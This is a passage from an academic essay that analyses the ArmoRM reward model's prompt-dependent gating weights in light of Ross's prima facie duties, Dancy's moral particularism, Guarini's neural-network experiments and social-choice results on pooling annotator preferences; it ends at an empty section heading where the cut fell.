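The gate is closer to Ross's view than MedEthEx is in two respects. First, when an autonomy difference of 3 satisfies MedEthEx's clause, harm and benefit make no difference to the verdict, whereas under a gate they would still reduce the margin. Second, the Andersons set out to produce the kind of general rule for resolving conflicts that Ross thought nobody could give. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique of their work, observes that Ross did not think of his theory as a decision procedure. The same objection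 could be made to ArmoRM, since a trained gate is also a fixed function from inputs to weights. But nobody has to be able to state that function as a rule, so it is closer to Ross's picture of a trained perception than a list of clauses is.

The same critique considers the objection that moral goods cannot be given numbers. For example, a guest who arrives fifteen minutes late at a friend's wedding and offers fifteen dollars in compensation has misunderstood friendship. The critique replies that every attempt at machine ethics faces this problem, and that people find it equally strange to rate their pain from 1 to 10 but usually manage it when a doctor insists. It proposes starting machines on Ross's duties and expects them to move eventually to a form of utilitarianism. ArmoRM's heads also assume that moral goods can be given numbers, since they learned from ratings of qualities such as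 honesty.

### Attributes that are not duties

The most obvious objection to the analogy is that most of the attributes ArmoRM weighs, such as coherence and verbosity, have no moral standing of their own. For example, no one has a duty to write code in a particular style.

A defender can treat many of these attributes as parts of beneficence, since readable code and coherent explanations both help the person who asked for them. On this view, moving weight from coherence to code readability changes what counts as good help without weighing one duty against another. Only a few of the weights, such as those on honesty and safety, could express a conflict between duties. All the weights also sum to a fixed total, so the weight on honesty can fall simply because a prompt asks for code. Comparing honesty with safety for the same prompt avoids this problem, because the ratio of their weights does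 not depend on the total weight given to the other attributes.

ArmoRM also lacks attributes for most of the duties on Ross's list. It has none for gratitude, reparation or justice, and it covers only the part of fidelity that concerns truthfulness. These gaps affect ordinary conversations. If an assistant gave wrong advice three turns earlier, Ross's theory would support a duty to correct it. ArmoRM may reward the correction as helpful or truthful, but it has no head that scores it as reparation.

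One can reply that the objection applies to ArmoRM's list of attributes, not to its architecture. Uğur and colleagues chose five attributes to suit Turkish law, and a developer could likewise use Ross's seven duties. *Deep Value Benchmark* has already adapted six of them to the behaviour of AI systems, leaving out gratitude. The developer would need ratings of answers on each duty, then comparisons in which the duties favour different answers. This seems feasible, and I see nothing in the architecture that would prevent it.

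Gating would still differ from Ross's account, because Ross was willing to recognise new duties in new circumstances. GenEth can add a duty when a case requires one, but a gate has a fixed number of outputs, so adding a duty takes a new head, new ratings and another round of training.

### What a prompt leaves out

A better list would not help if the gate lacked the facts that decide how much each duty matters. Fidelity, reparation and gratitude all depend on the past, and Ross wanted people to study the whole situation before judging. ArmoRM's gate receives a request and any earlier turns of the conversation. Someone who asks for help writing a message to cancel dinner with a friend may not mention that they have cancelled twice before or that the friend is ill.

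The gate also sets its weights from the prompt alone, without the answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal reward model whose non-negative weights depend on the prompt and both answers, on the ground that all three are needed to tell which qualities matter. Suppose someone asks a harmless question about headaches and one answer recommends a dangerous dose. If the gate has given safety a weight of 0.05, the worst possible safety score lowers that answer's reward by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, before the correction for length. Ross would not have this problem, because the danger is part of what the act would do.

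Letting the weights depend on the answers would fix this but would create other problems. If each answer had its own weights, an answer might win because its weights happened to favour its strengths. If each pair had its own weights, the model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, leaving no best answer to correspond to duty proper. Weights that depend only on the prompt judge every answer to it by the same standard, which is an advantage for a theory that compares all the acts open to an agent.

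The missing information matters more for some prompts than for others. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) uses a case very close to Ross's, in which a community organisation can keep its commitment to run a workshop for four people or run a different one for seven. The prompt states both the promise and the numbers, and the architecture of one of the models in the study exposes the weights behind the trade-off. According to the paper, a changed recommendation would not by itself prove that an intervention had altered the model's priorities. The intervention might instead have damaged the model's ability to compare four with seven, or made it favour whichever option comes first.

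## Moral particularism and features that can count for or against

The comparison with Ross assumes that honesty always counts in an answer's favour and that only its weight changes from prompt to prompt. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to develop particularism, rejects this assumption. In his view, a feature that makes one act better can make another worse and make no difference to a third. If he is right, a gate that can only raise and lower weights, without reversing their sign, cannot represent how context turns a reason for an act into a reason against it.

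### Reasons and the conditions they depend on

Dancy's central claim is *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the other side. The opposing view, *atomism*, holds that a reason keeps its polarity, so a feature that counts for an act in one case counts for acts wherever it occurs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy begins with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if I also believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, not even an outweighed one. Reasons for action seem to behave similarly. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it can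 be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy sees no ground for thinking that moral reasons work differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), by the generalists Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, uses the example of a funny remark to explain Dancy's vocabulary. The humour can be a reason to make the remark, a reason against making it (at a funeral, say), or no reason either way. A receptive audience is an *enabler*, because without it the humour would be no reason to speak. If the remark would also be offensive, the offence may be a *defeater* or *disabler*, which means that the humour is no longer a reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. An unduly sombre mood can be an *intensifier*, which strengthens the humour as a reason, while an *attenuator* weakens a reason.

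Dancy insists that these conditions are not themselves reasons. If I promised to do something, the promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody threatened me into promising is not a further reason, but if someone had, the promise would not count. An atomist can try to include the conditions in the reason, so that the real reason is "I promised, nobody forced me, and the act is not immoral". Dancy replies that this guarantees only that the description contains a reason, not that the whole description is one. The philosopher Brad Hooker thinks the distinction between reasons and enablers is unnecessary, and argues that particularism would not follow from it anyway.

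Ross falls between generalism and particularism. He is a generalist about prima facie duties, because he thinks that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. He is much closer to particularism about duty proper, since he offers no exceptionless principles and leaves the verdict to judgment. According to Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, Ross thought that the way considerations combine into a verdict is too sensitive to context for principles to capture. Particularists think the same about whether a feature counts at all, and in which direction. In a 1983 line quoted in Paya's *Jonathan Dancy's Particularism* (2008), Dancy presented particularism as the end of a progression from monists, who accept one moral principle, to pluralists, who accept many, to particularists, who accept none.

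Dancy offers counterexamples to Ross's claim that a feature counts the same way in every case. One is a promise not to keep one's next three promises. Another is wiping a torturer's brow, which would be considerate, but his sweat is hardly a reason to do it. Dancy also asks how Ross could tell from one case that a feature counts the same way in all of them. The usual answer is to isolate the feature and ask whether it would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. Dancy objects that any feature passes this test, because the only relevant feature settles the matter by definition. He compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the pitch.

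ArmoRM passes the isolation test by construction. For any prompt, if two answers have the same scores on every attribute except honesty, the one with the higher honesty score gets the higher reward. Ross believed in this regularity, and Dancy denies it.

### Which of these roles the gate can play

The gate can still do much of what Dancy's vocabulary describes.

| Role of the context | Effect on a reason | What ArmoRM's gate can do |
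|---|---|---|
| Intensifier | strengthens it | raise the attribute's weight |
| Attenuator | weakens it | lower the weight |
| Enabler | lets the feature count | raise the weight from almost zero |
| Disabler | stops the feature counting | lower the weight to almost zero |
| Reversal of polarity | turns a reason for into a reason against | nothing |

In practice, a weight near zero usually has almost the same effect as a weight of zero. Suppose someone asks for advice about a bereavement and the gate gives code readability a weight of 0.001. A difference of 0.5 on that attribute changes the reward by 0.0005. With the scaling factor β at its starting value of 100, this moves the predicted probability of preference from 0.5 to about 0.51.

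In principle, though, a small weight differs from none. On Dancy's account, a promise made at gunpoint gives the victim no reason to pay, whereas a model with any positive weight on promise-keeping scores paying higher when all else is equal. Because the softmax gives every duty a positive weight, it keeps outweighed duties in the sum but also prevents the gate from removing a duty that gives no reason in a particular case. A gate that can output exact zeros, like the one Kong and colleagues use to mix language models, would easily fix this.

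ArmoRM is more strictly limited when a feature's polarity changes with the prompt. Intellectual complexity might count in favour of an answer to a graduate student's question about vaccines and against an answer to a ten-year-old's. ArmoRM can shift weight from complexity to coherence for the child, but it cannot make complexity count against an answer.

Honesty raises the same problem in a bluffing game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the holist view that lying may be a reason *for* a move in such a game because it makes the game more exciting. Suppose a user asks an assistant to play the spy in a party game and then asks whether it is the spy. Let a lie have invented scores of 0.1 for honesty and 0.9 for instruction following, and a confession 0.9 and 0.3. With weights of 0.05 on honesty and 0.5 on instruction following, the lie wins by 0.455 to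 0.195. The model can therefore choose the lie, but only because the gain in instruction following outweighs the loss in honesty. Atomists explain the game the same way, holding that lying still counts against the move but is outweighed by the players' harmless pleasure. Particularists complain that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. ArmoRM's architecture has the same assumption built in, so its behaviour cannot be evidence for atomism.

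Verbosity is the exception, because the correction for length can make its net coefficient negative. Suppose the correction constant λ is 0.5 for every other attribute and zero for verbosity. For a prompt that asks for a long essay, the gate might give verbosity a weight of 0.4, so its net coefficient is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. For a yes-or-no question, the weight might be 0.05, so the net coefficient is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.425. Length would then count in favour of the essay and against the yes-or-no answer.

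How often this happens depends on the constants. Taken literally, Wang and colleagues' formula also corrects the verbosity score. This cancels verbosity's own gate weight and leaves a coefficient that is negative unless some of the other constants are negative. On either reading, the minus sign comes from a correlation across a whole dataset, and verbosity is not a moral duty. Still, the exception shows that a reward model can work well with a negative coefficient.

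### Two ways round the limit

The gate could assign negative weights if the softmax were replaced with a function that can go below zero. The Bradley-Terry loss does not require positive weights. Without the softmax, each training step changes the weight on attribute i in proportion to β(1 − p)Δᵢ, in the same notation as before, so the direction of the change depends only on whether the chosen answer scores higher or lower than the rejected one on that attribute. If people keep choosing the less complex answer for children, and nothing else explains the choice, the weight on complexity drops below zero and continues to decrease.

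A gate that could output negative weights would fit Dancy's view better but Ross's worse. A consideration that sometimes counts against an act is not a prima facie duty in Ross's sense, so the weights could no longer represent how stringent each duty is. They would also be harder to interpret. ArmoRM has two attributes that come close to meaning "true", and when two predictors overlap this much, a fitted model often gives one a large positive coefficient and the other a negative one. The negative coefficient then corrects for double counting and doesn't show that truth counts against an answer. There is also a practical danger, because on any prompt where honesty had a negative weight, a language model trained on the reward would score higher by being less honest.

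The other way around the limit requires no change to ArmoRM, because its attribute heads take both the prompt and the answer as input. An honesty head could, in principle, detect the party game and give the spy's lie a high score. Honesty would keep its positive weight, and the lie would win partly because of its honesty score. The philosopher Roger Crisp defends atomism in a similar way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Crisp grants that lying can count for or against an act but holds that dishonesty always counts against it, and a bluff in a game is not dishonest. Dancy would answer that even virtues can count against an act, since a spy can be too honest, and that a situation sometimes calls for a cruel response.

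In the analogy with Ross, only the gate sets how much a duty matters. Whoever is right about the virtues, this solution builds that judgment into the heads' scores. If the honesty head gives the bluff 0.9 because the game makes lying harmless, the score already includes the effect of context on the duty, and the gate weights don't show this. A high score could mean that the answer contains no falsehood, or that it contains one that doesn't matter here. The head must also have learned to make such allowances from its ratings. A rubric that covers only whether statements are true teaches it to mark down every bluff.

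Neither change helps when the gate has to depend on a decisive fact about the answer, for example that one of two jokes is offensive.

### Whether a trained gate is a principle

Paul Churchland (1998) describes training a neural network as gradually imposing a function on its input-output behaviour. ArmoRM's gate is such a function. It makes the weights on reward attributes depend on context, and it is finite, since it fits in a file. It may therefore seem to refute the particularist by showing that someone can write down context-sensitive weighing.

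Generalists had already made the logical part of this argument. Väyrynen in 2004, and McKeever and Ridge in 2005, pointed out that holism leaves open whether a principle could capture how reasons, enablers and defeaters work. For example, the principle "A promise counts in favour of an act unless it was forced or the act is immoral" allows the same feature to count in one case and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Ridge and McKeever cites Kant, a firm generalist, as a precedent. On their reading, Kant held that the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour when the happiness and its pursuit are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing.

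Dancy concedes that holism is logically compatible with true moral principles, but says that under holism they would be "cosmic accidents" that philosophers would have no reason to look for. The generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good *is* being pleasure without malice, then pleasure can count for or against, and the principle that governs it isn't an accident because it follows from what goodness is.

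ArmoRM illustrates how weights can vary under a fixed rule, and the generalists seem clearly right that this is possible. It doesn't show that moral truth has such a rule, because particularists already accept that a function from descriptions to verdicts exists. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, which implies that some function takes a complete description of any act, and the world around it, to the correct verdict. Neither side calls this function a principle, because a principle has to pick out the features that explain the verdict. As Väyrynen observes, a complete description of a right act includes facts irrelevant to its rightness, such as its having taken place east of Hollywood.

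The gate is much more compact than that function but has a similar defect, since nothing in training stops it from using the topic, phrasing or length of the question. If it outputs 0.6 for safety on a question about chemicals, the number does not explain why safety matters more there. Väyrynen adds that a principle must be something a person can consider, accept or doubt, and nobody can do that with the gate's six million parameters.

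A principle can also serve more modestly as a *guide* if conscientious people act well more reliably with it than without it. A gate might do this without explaining anything, just as a weather model can be useful to someone who doesn't understand it. Particularists don't object to useful summaries of past cases. Dancy thinks the most defensible version of particularism allows that there may be some moral principles and denies only that moral thought depends on having them. Even a gate that perfectly matched a wise person's judgments would not refute this version, since an accurate summary of someone's judgments does not show that they needed the summary to make them.

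### The pattern argument

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith tried to close this gap. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, their argument starts from the claim that worlds identical in every natural respect are also identical morally. So for each complete set of natural properties a right act can have, any act with those properties is right. There are infinitely many such sets, yet people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and apply it correctly to new ones. The argument holds that they could not do this unless the sets had something in common that a learner could recognize. A statement of what they have in common would be a moral principle.

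Dancy accepts most of this but denies that competence requires a common property. People learn the word "bird" by picking up what is typical of birds, such as flying and having feathers. Penguins cannot fly and some newly hatched birds have no feathers, but they have enough of the typical properties to count as birds. "Right" might work the same way, though this is an open question that the analogy with birds cannot settle.

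McKeever and Ridge give a version of the argument that allows for holism. They argue that someone who judges reliably in new circumstances must be responding to a finite number of considerations, with a finite number of enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways. Critics reply that people know a great deal in other fields without such principles, and that even a wise person may fail in entirely new circumstances.

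A gate is a finite learner of the kind the pattern argument describes, because it learns from a limited set of comparisons and then sets weights for new prompts. It predicted preferences better than fixed weights did, so some pattern presumably connects kinds of prompt with trade-offs. But a network can succeed by measuring how closely a prompt resembles typical examples, without finding a property that all prompts of that kind share. The gate's success therefore supports Dancy's appeal to prototypes as much as it supports the pattern argument.

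In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy replied to the argument that people learn moral concepts from examples, and that only a generalist can allow the similarities between examples that this learning requires. He argued that the inference is unsound. He later compared moral experience to knowing the word "and", which does different things in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". A competent speaker knows a range of contributions the word can make and needs no core meaning. Likewise, someone who has seen cruelty matter in many ways knows what to look out for.

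However, earlier cases affect Dancy's learner and a gate differently. On Dancy's view, if a feature mattered in an earlier case, the learner has a reason to check whether it matters now, but never a reason to conclude that it must. A gate has no separate step for checking, so a higher weight on safety carries over to similar prompts whether or not safety matters there.

### Guarini's experiments with Jack and Jill

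Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network follows rules, including the algorithm that trains it, but none of them is about killing or lying. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion, and Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early experiment with 22 training cases. For example, "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved" was labeled permissible, and "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money" was labeled impermissible. The network did fairly well on 38 further cases. However, it could acquire a bias for or against one sex if Jack and Jill did not appear in matching training cases, and it could not produce a principle or rationale for its classifications.

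Guarini's *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes a later network, the Moral Case Classifier. Guarini fed it each case one phrase at a time, starting with who acts and whether they kill or allow someone to die, then adding motives from a list of six and consequences from a list of eight. The network had 24 hidden units and a working memory that carried earlier phrases forward. Its target output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. It learned much better when it had to classify the case as the phrases arrived than when it classified only at the end. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more.

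Some cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a kidnapped person whose kidneys keep a famous violinist alive. Guarini labelled it permissible to let someone die in order to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for the same purpose. The network's outputs matched these labels in all 66 test cases of the two kinds.

Guarini then tested what each feature contributed. When the input was only "Jill kills Jack", which was not a training case, the output was "impermissible". When an unfamiliar code replaced the action and the consequence was freedom from an imposed burden, the output was "permissible". This suggests that killing counted against an act and freedom counted for it, even though the output for killing for freedom was "impermissible".

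Guarini treated the values of the network's 24 hidden units as a point and compared each case with the clusters of permissible and impermissible cases, using a distance measure that accounts for each cluster's spread. More surprisingly, one case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the *permissible* cluster, even though the network finally classed it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that killing and freedom from a burden each keep their direction throughout the network but change in size, so that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden layer and killing outweighs freedom at the output. Among the other features, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved cases towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved them towards the permissible side.

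Guarini calls a rule that fixes the direction of a feature's contribution but lets its size vary a *weak contributory standard*. ArmoRM's gate imposes such a standard on every attribute but verbosity. Guarini's network had no such restriction, so it learned its constant directions from training. They may not prove much about ethics, though, because Guarini chose the labels. If the labels include no case in which a feature's direction reverses, training gives a network little basis for learning that it can.

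The analysis works best against the view, which Dancy doesn't hold, that killing-for-freedom contributes as an indivisible whole, since the parts plainly had effects of their own. Dancy allows features a default polarity, which context can cancel or reverse. Guarini answers this more moderate view with a thought experiment. A large person is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped inside can escape only by killing that person. In a second version, they need only wound the person gravely, and in a third, they need only ask the person to make an effort. Killing seems morally much more like wounding than like asking, which would be hard to explain if saving many lives had disabled the reason against killing. The argument is persuasive about the cave, where killing does seem to keep its negative weight, but it doesn't address the bluffing game. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral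 Cognition*, Guarini likewise doubts that Dancy's particularism can account for such degrees of similarity between cases.

Neither Guarini's network nor ArmoRM's gate produces reasons for its outputs. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes the network's internal space as structured by implicit reasons that the network cannot represent or communicate, though another process might use them. For Guarini, whether such reasons amount to principles depends on whether they are *surveyable*, meaning short enough for a person to use as premises. A standard can still hold with an endless list of intensifiers and attenuators, because these change only how much a feature contributes, but an endless list of enablers and disablers would undermine it, because nobody could then say when the feature counts.

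In ArmoRM, the rule that honesty counts in an answer's favour is easy to state and holds for every prompt, but the circumstances that set honesty's weight are spread across the whole network and may be impossible to summarise. If a short list of conditions predicts most of the weights, the gate comes close to the kind of principle that generalists look for. If no such list exists, the gate is more like Ross's own position, in which the directions are fixed but the weights can't be reduced to rules.

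## The case that the gate reproduces average trade-offs

On a deflationary view, the weights set by ArmoRM's gate are unrelated to how much honesty or safety matters. Training rewards the gate only for predicting which of two answers somebody picked, and the weights that do this best are the ones that fit everyone's combined choices on prompts the model treats as alike. The gate therefore learns a *conditional average*, the typical trade-off for a given kind of prompt. A weight of 0.6 on safety would then resemble the average tip in a city's restaurants, which varies with the size of the bill and the time of day but doesn't measure what anyone ought to leave. Ross and his particularist critics disagree about how considerations bear on an act, but describing the gate in either side's terms assumes that its weights are related to how much those considerations matter.

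A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers to the same prompt, and a share s of them pick answer A. If the model predicts A with probability q, its average loss on these comparisons is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = s. The best the model can do is to reproduce the share. The annotators might have weighed honesty against kindness with great care, or counted the words, or tossed a biased coin, and as long as the shares came out the same, training would push the gate towards the same weights.

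### Differences that the prompt predicts

The gate looks discerning because the average trade-off differs from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose half of the prompts ask what a medical test result means and half ask for comments on a poem written for a friend. Each prompt comes with a candid answer and a kind one. The candid answers all have the same attribute scores, and so do the kind ones. Annotators prefer the candid answer 90% of the time for the test results and 30% of the time for the poems. A model with fixed weights has to favour the same answer for both kinds of prompt, so it matches their preferences at most 60% of the time. A gate can match them 80% of the time by favouring candour for the test results and kindness for the poems.

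A gate can predict choices better than fixed weights even if it has learned only the average trade-off for each kind of prompt, so we can't use its accuracy to decide between the deflationary view and a Rossian one.

The gate has no information about who is choosing, so it can't learn what separates the 90% of annotators from the 10% who read the same question about a test result and disagreed. It also averages over any fact that annotators assumed but the prompt leaves out, such as whether the poet's friend is dying.

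A follower of Ross can accept all this. If annotators weigh duties well, predicting their choices on each kind of prompt means tracking their weighing, and an average of good judgments is still evidence of how stringent a duty is. So the dispute is about what pooling does to disagreement and whose choices were pooled.

### Candour and kindness

Suppose someone shows an assistant a first novel and asks for an opinion. One answer is candid, the other is kind, and 60% of annotators prefer the candid one. Candour and kindness are the only attributes, and the candid answer leads by 1 on candour and trails by 1 on kindness. If g is the weight on candour and 1 − g the weight on kindness, the candid answer's overall lead is g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1. For the Bradley-Terry model to predict 60%, the weights have to satisfy

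β(2g − 1) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The weight on candour is about 0.70 with β = 1, about 0.55 with β = 4, and 0.502 with β = 100, the value at which ArmoRM's training starts. The same choices are therefore consistent with a strong lean towards candour or almost none. ArmoRM uses a single β for all prompts, so one can still compare its weights between prompts, but the size of a weight means little on its own.

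Suppose that the annotators form two camps, with 60% giving candour a weight of 0.9 and 40% giving it 0.1, and that each camp always picks the answer it favours. The mean weight is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The gate's weight equals this mean only if β is about 2.5. Otherwise it matches neither camp nor the mean.

Having annotators who behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes doesn't help much. If both camps choose with some randomness, each with β = 4, the first picks the candid answer 96% of the time and the second 4%, for a pooled share of 59.2%. A single model with the same β fits this share with a weight of about 0.547, still short of 0.58. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain the general reason in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Averaging several people's logistic curves does not produce the logistic curve of their average preference. They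 also show that nobody can recover the average preference from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

A very different population can produce the same data. Suppose everyone thinks candour matters slightly more here, but finds the choice so close that each person would pick the candid answer on six days out of ten. The result is again 60 to 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about an even split. With one comparison per annotator, an indifferent population looks the same as one divided between strong opposing preferences. This is a serious problem for a moral reading of the weights, because the gate assigns the same weights in both cases, even though only people in the undecided population think the two duties are almost equally stringent.

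The reward model's predicted probability preserves the 60–40 split in the pooled data, but its score always ranks the candid answer first, and the minority's preferences only reduce the margin. A language model trained hard enough on that score would therefore be candid with every novelist.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling favours the majority's choice when there are only two answers, but it can give stranger results when there are more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid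 programme for students from low-income families, so training lowers the score of answers that mention it. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but does serious harm to the students who needed to know about the grant.

They prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random other answer from the data. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the scores that fit best, a small change to the score of answer y cannot reduce the loss, and this implies

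Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The model's predicted win rate for y against the other answers equals y's actual win rate. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a paper on voting rules for language models, gives an example in which two people out of five rank red above green and green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red and red above green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people like blue best. The Borda count favours whatever is widely acceptable over what a majority likes best, and it can favour mediocrity. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group of users who strongly want long summaries,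 another who strongly want short ones, and a third with a slight preference for medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average value of the three but the highest Borda count.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers the dataset contains. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the sample. Raising its share to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. They show this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that the same reasoning extends to reward models. Adding paraphrases of one answer can have a similar effect. Although Ross would agree that one's duty depends on what else one could do, it would be very odd if candour outranked kindness in some case because a dataset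 contained a few more evasive answers.

The theorem doesn't apply exactly to ArmoRM. It assumes that training can give each answer any score, whereas the gate can only set 19 weights on scores that the attribute heads have already fixed. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that no rule that is linear in fixed features can reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues even describe constructed cases in which every annotator prefers answer A to answer B but such a linear model, once trained, scores B higher, because one set of weights has to serve all the comparisons. Nobody has shown that ArmoRM does this, but these limits mean that the gate's average is, at best, a rough version of the Borda count.

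### Other ways of pooling choices

Later research has increasingly treated the pooling rule as a choice that developers make, knowingly or not. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training losses correspond to different voting rules. Many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training, which according to Halpern and colleagues amounts to ranking answers by how many majority contests they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions two more favourable results. Xiao and colleagues found that training respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and Hollender and Kraiczy found that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can restore respect for both unanimous and majority preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by how far they can fall short of the best attainable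 average welfare. The method with the best guarantee trains the language model directly on pairwise preferences, without ever reducing them to a single score.

Nothing in Ross's theory favours one of these rules over another. Two developers with the same annotators and the same answers can end up with different weights on honesty if they pool the choices differently, and it's hard to see what would make one set of weights the correct measure of the duty's stringency.

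*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with ArmoRM, proves that when annotators belong to subgroups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. MiCRo instead learns several reward functions, one for each subgroup it infers from the comparisons. Like ArmoRM's gate, a network takes the prompt and outputs positive weights that sum to one, but MiCRo's weights apply to the subgroups' probabilities of choosing each answer, so they represent how common each set of preferences is among the annotators. For the novel, MiCRo could in principle give the two camps weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and keep a separate ranking for each. A second stage of training uses information about the user, such as their instructions, to shift the weights towards the subgroup that suits them.

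ArmoRM's gate learns from pooled choices, so its weight on candour combines how much candour matters to people with how many people are on each side. The weights look like judgments of importance because they apply to attributes.

### Whose choices these are

An average also depends on whose judgments go into it, and ArmoRM's come from both people and language models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score answers against written standards, and *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo for all five coding attributes. People supplied the ratings in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The gate also learned from SHP, a collection of Reddit posts and comments with their votes.

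| Dataset | Who judged | Rated examples for the heads | Pairs for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 240,000 | 340,000 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| HelpSteer | about 200 US-based contractors | 35,000 | 37,000 |
| BeaverTails-30k | more than 70 college-educated crowdworkers, one per item | 30,000 | none |
| SHP | Reddit users, by voting | none | 93,000 |
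| HH-RLHF | human raters, judging either helpfulness or harmlessness | none | 157,000 |

OpenAI's models rated at least ten of the 19 attributes, including honesty and truthfulness, while crowdworkers rated safety. When the gate trades honesty against safety, it weighs GPT-4's ratings of honesty against crowdworkers' ratings of safety. Both attributes are defined fairly narrowly. In UltraFeedback, an answer is honest if it expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge. In BeaverTails, an answer is safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and animal abuse.

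Some of the labels used to train ArmoRM's gate leave little room for weighing. The gate learned partly from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of answer pairs that Wang and colleagues credit to a paper by Ji and colleagues. When Ji and colleagues had crowdworkers rank answers by harmlessness, they required every answer labelled safe to rank above every answer labelled unsafe. To the extent that such pairs taught the gate to put safety first, it learned a rule set by the researchers.

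HH-RLHF raises a more general problem, because a reward model trained on it learns a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that raters were never asked to make. Raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what trade-off a reward model learns from both halves by counting how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

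| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The middling result for both halves comes from mixing two sets of instructions, and doesn't reflect anyone's view of how to balance the two aims. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, and scored answers by the low end of that range. One version of this model favoured the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time and had a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

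The prompts in the harmlessness half include many harmful requests, so a gate could partly undo the mixing by learning to predict from the prompt which instructions the raters probably had, and raising the weight on safety accordingly. The weight would then rise just where Wang and colleagues wanted it to, and an observer might well take this for good judgment, although no rater had compared safety with anything else. The same could happen with mathematics problems, since many come from a dataset that labels only mathematical reasoning. This is perhaps the best argument for the deflationary view, because it explains the pattern that most resembles Ross's theory without assuming that anyone weighed duties.

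Even where people did choose freely, they may have responded to simple features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* examines six widely used preference datasets and finds that 5 to 10 simple concepts account for much of what a model can predict about people's choices. One is a dislike of answers that express uncertainty. Since expressing uncertainty counts as honesty in UltraFeedback, people with this dislike would lower the gate's weight on honesty without having a view on how much honesty matters.

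### When an average beats the judge

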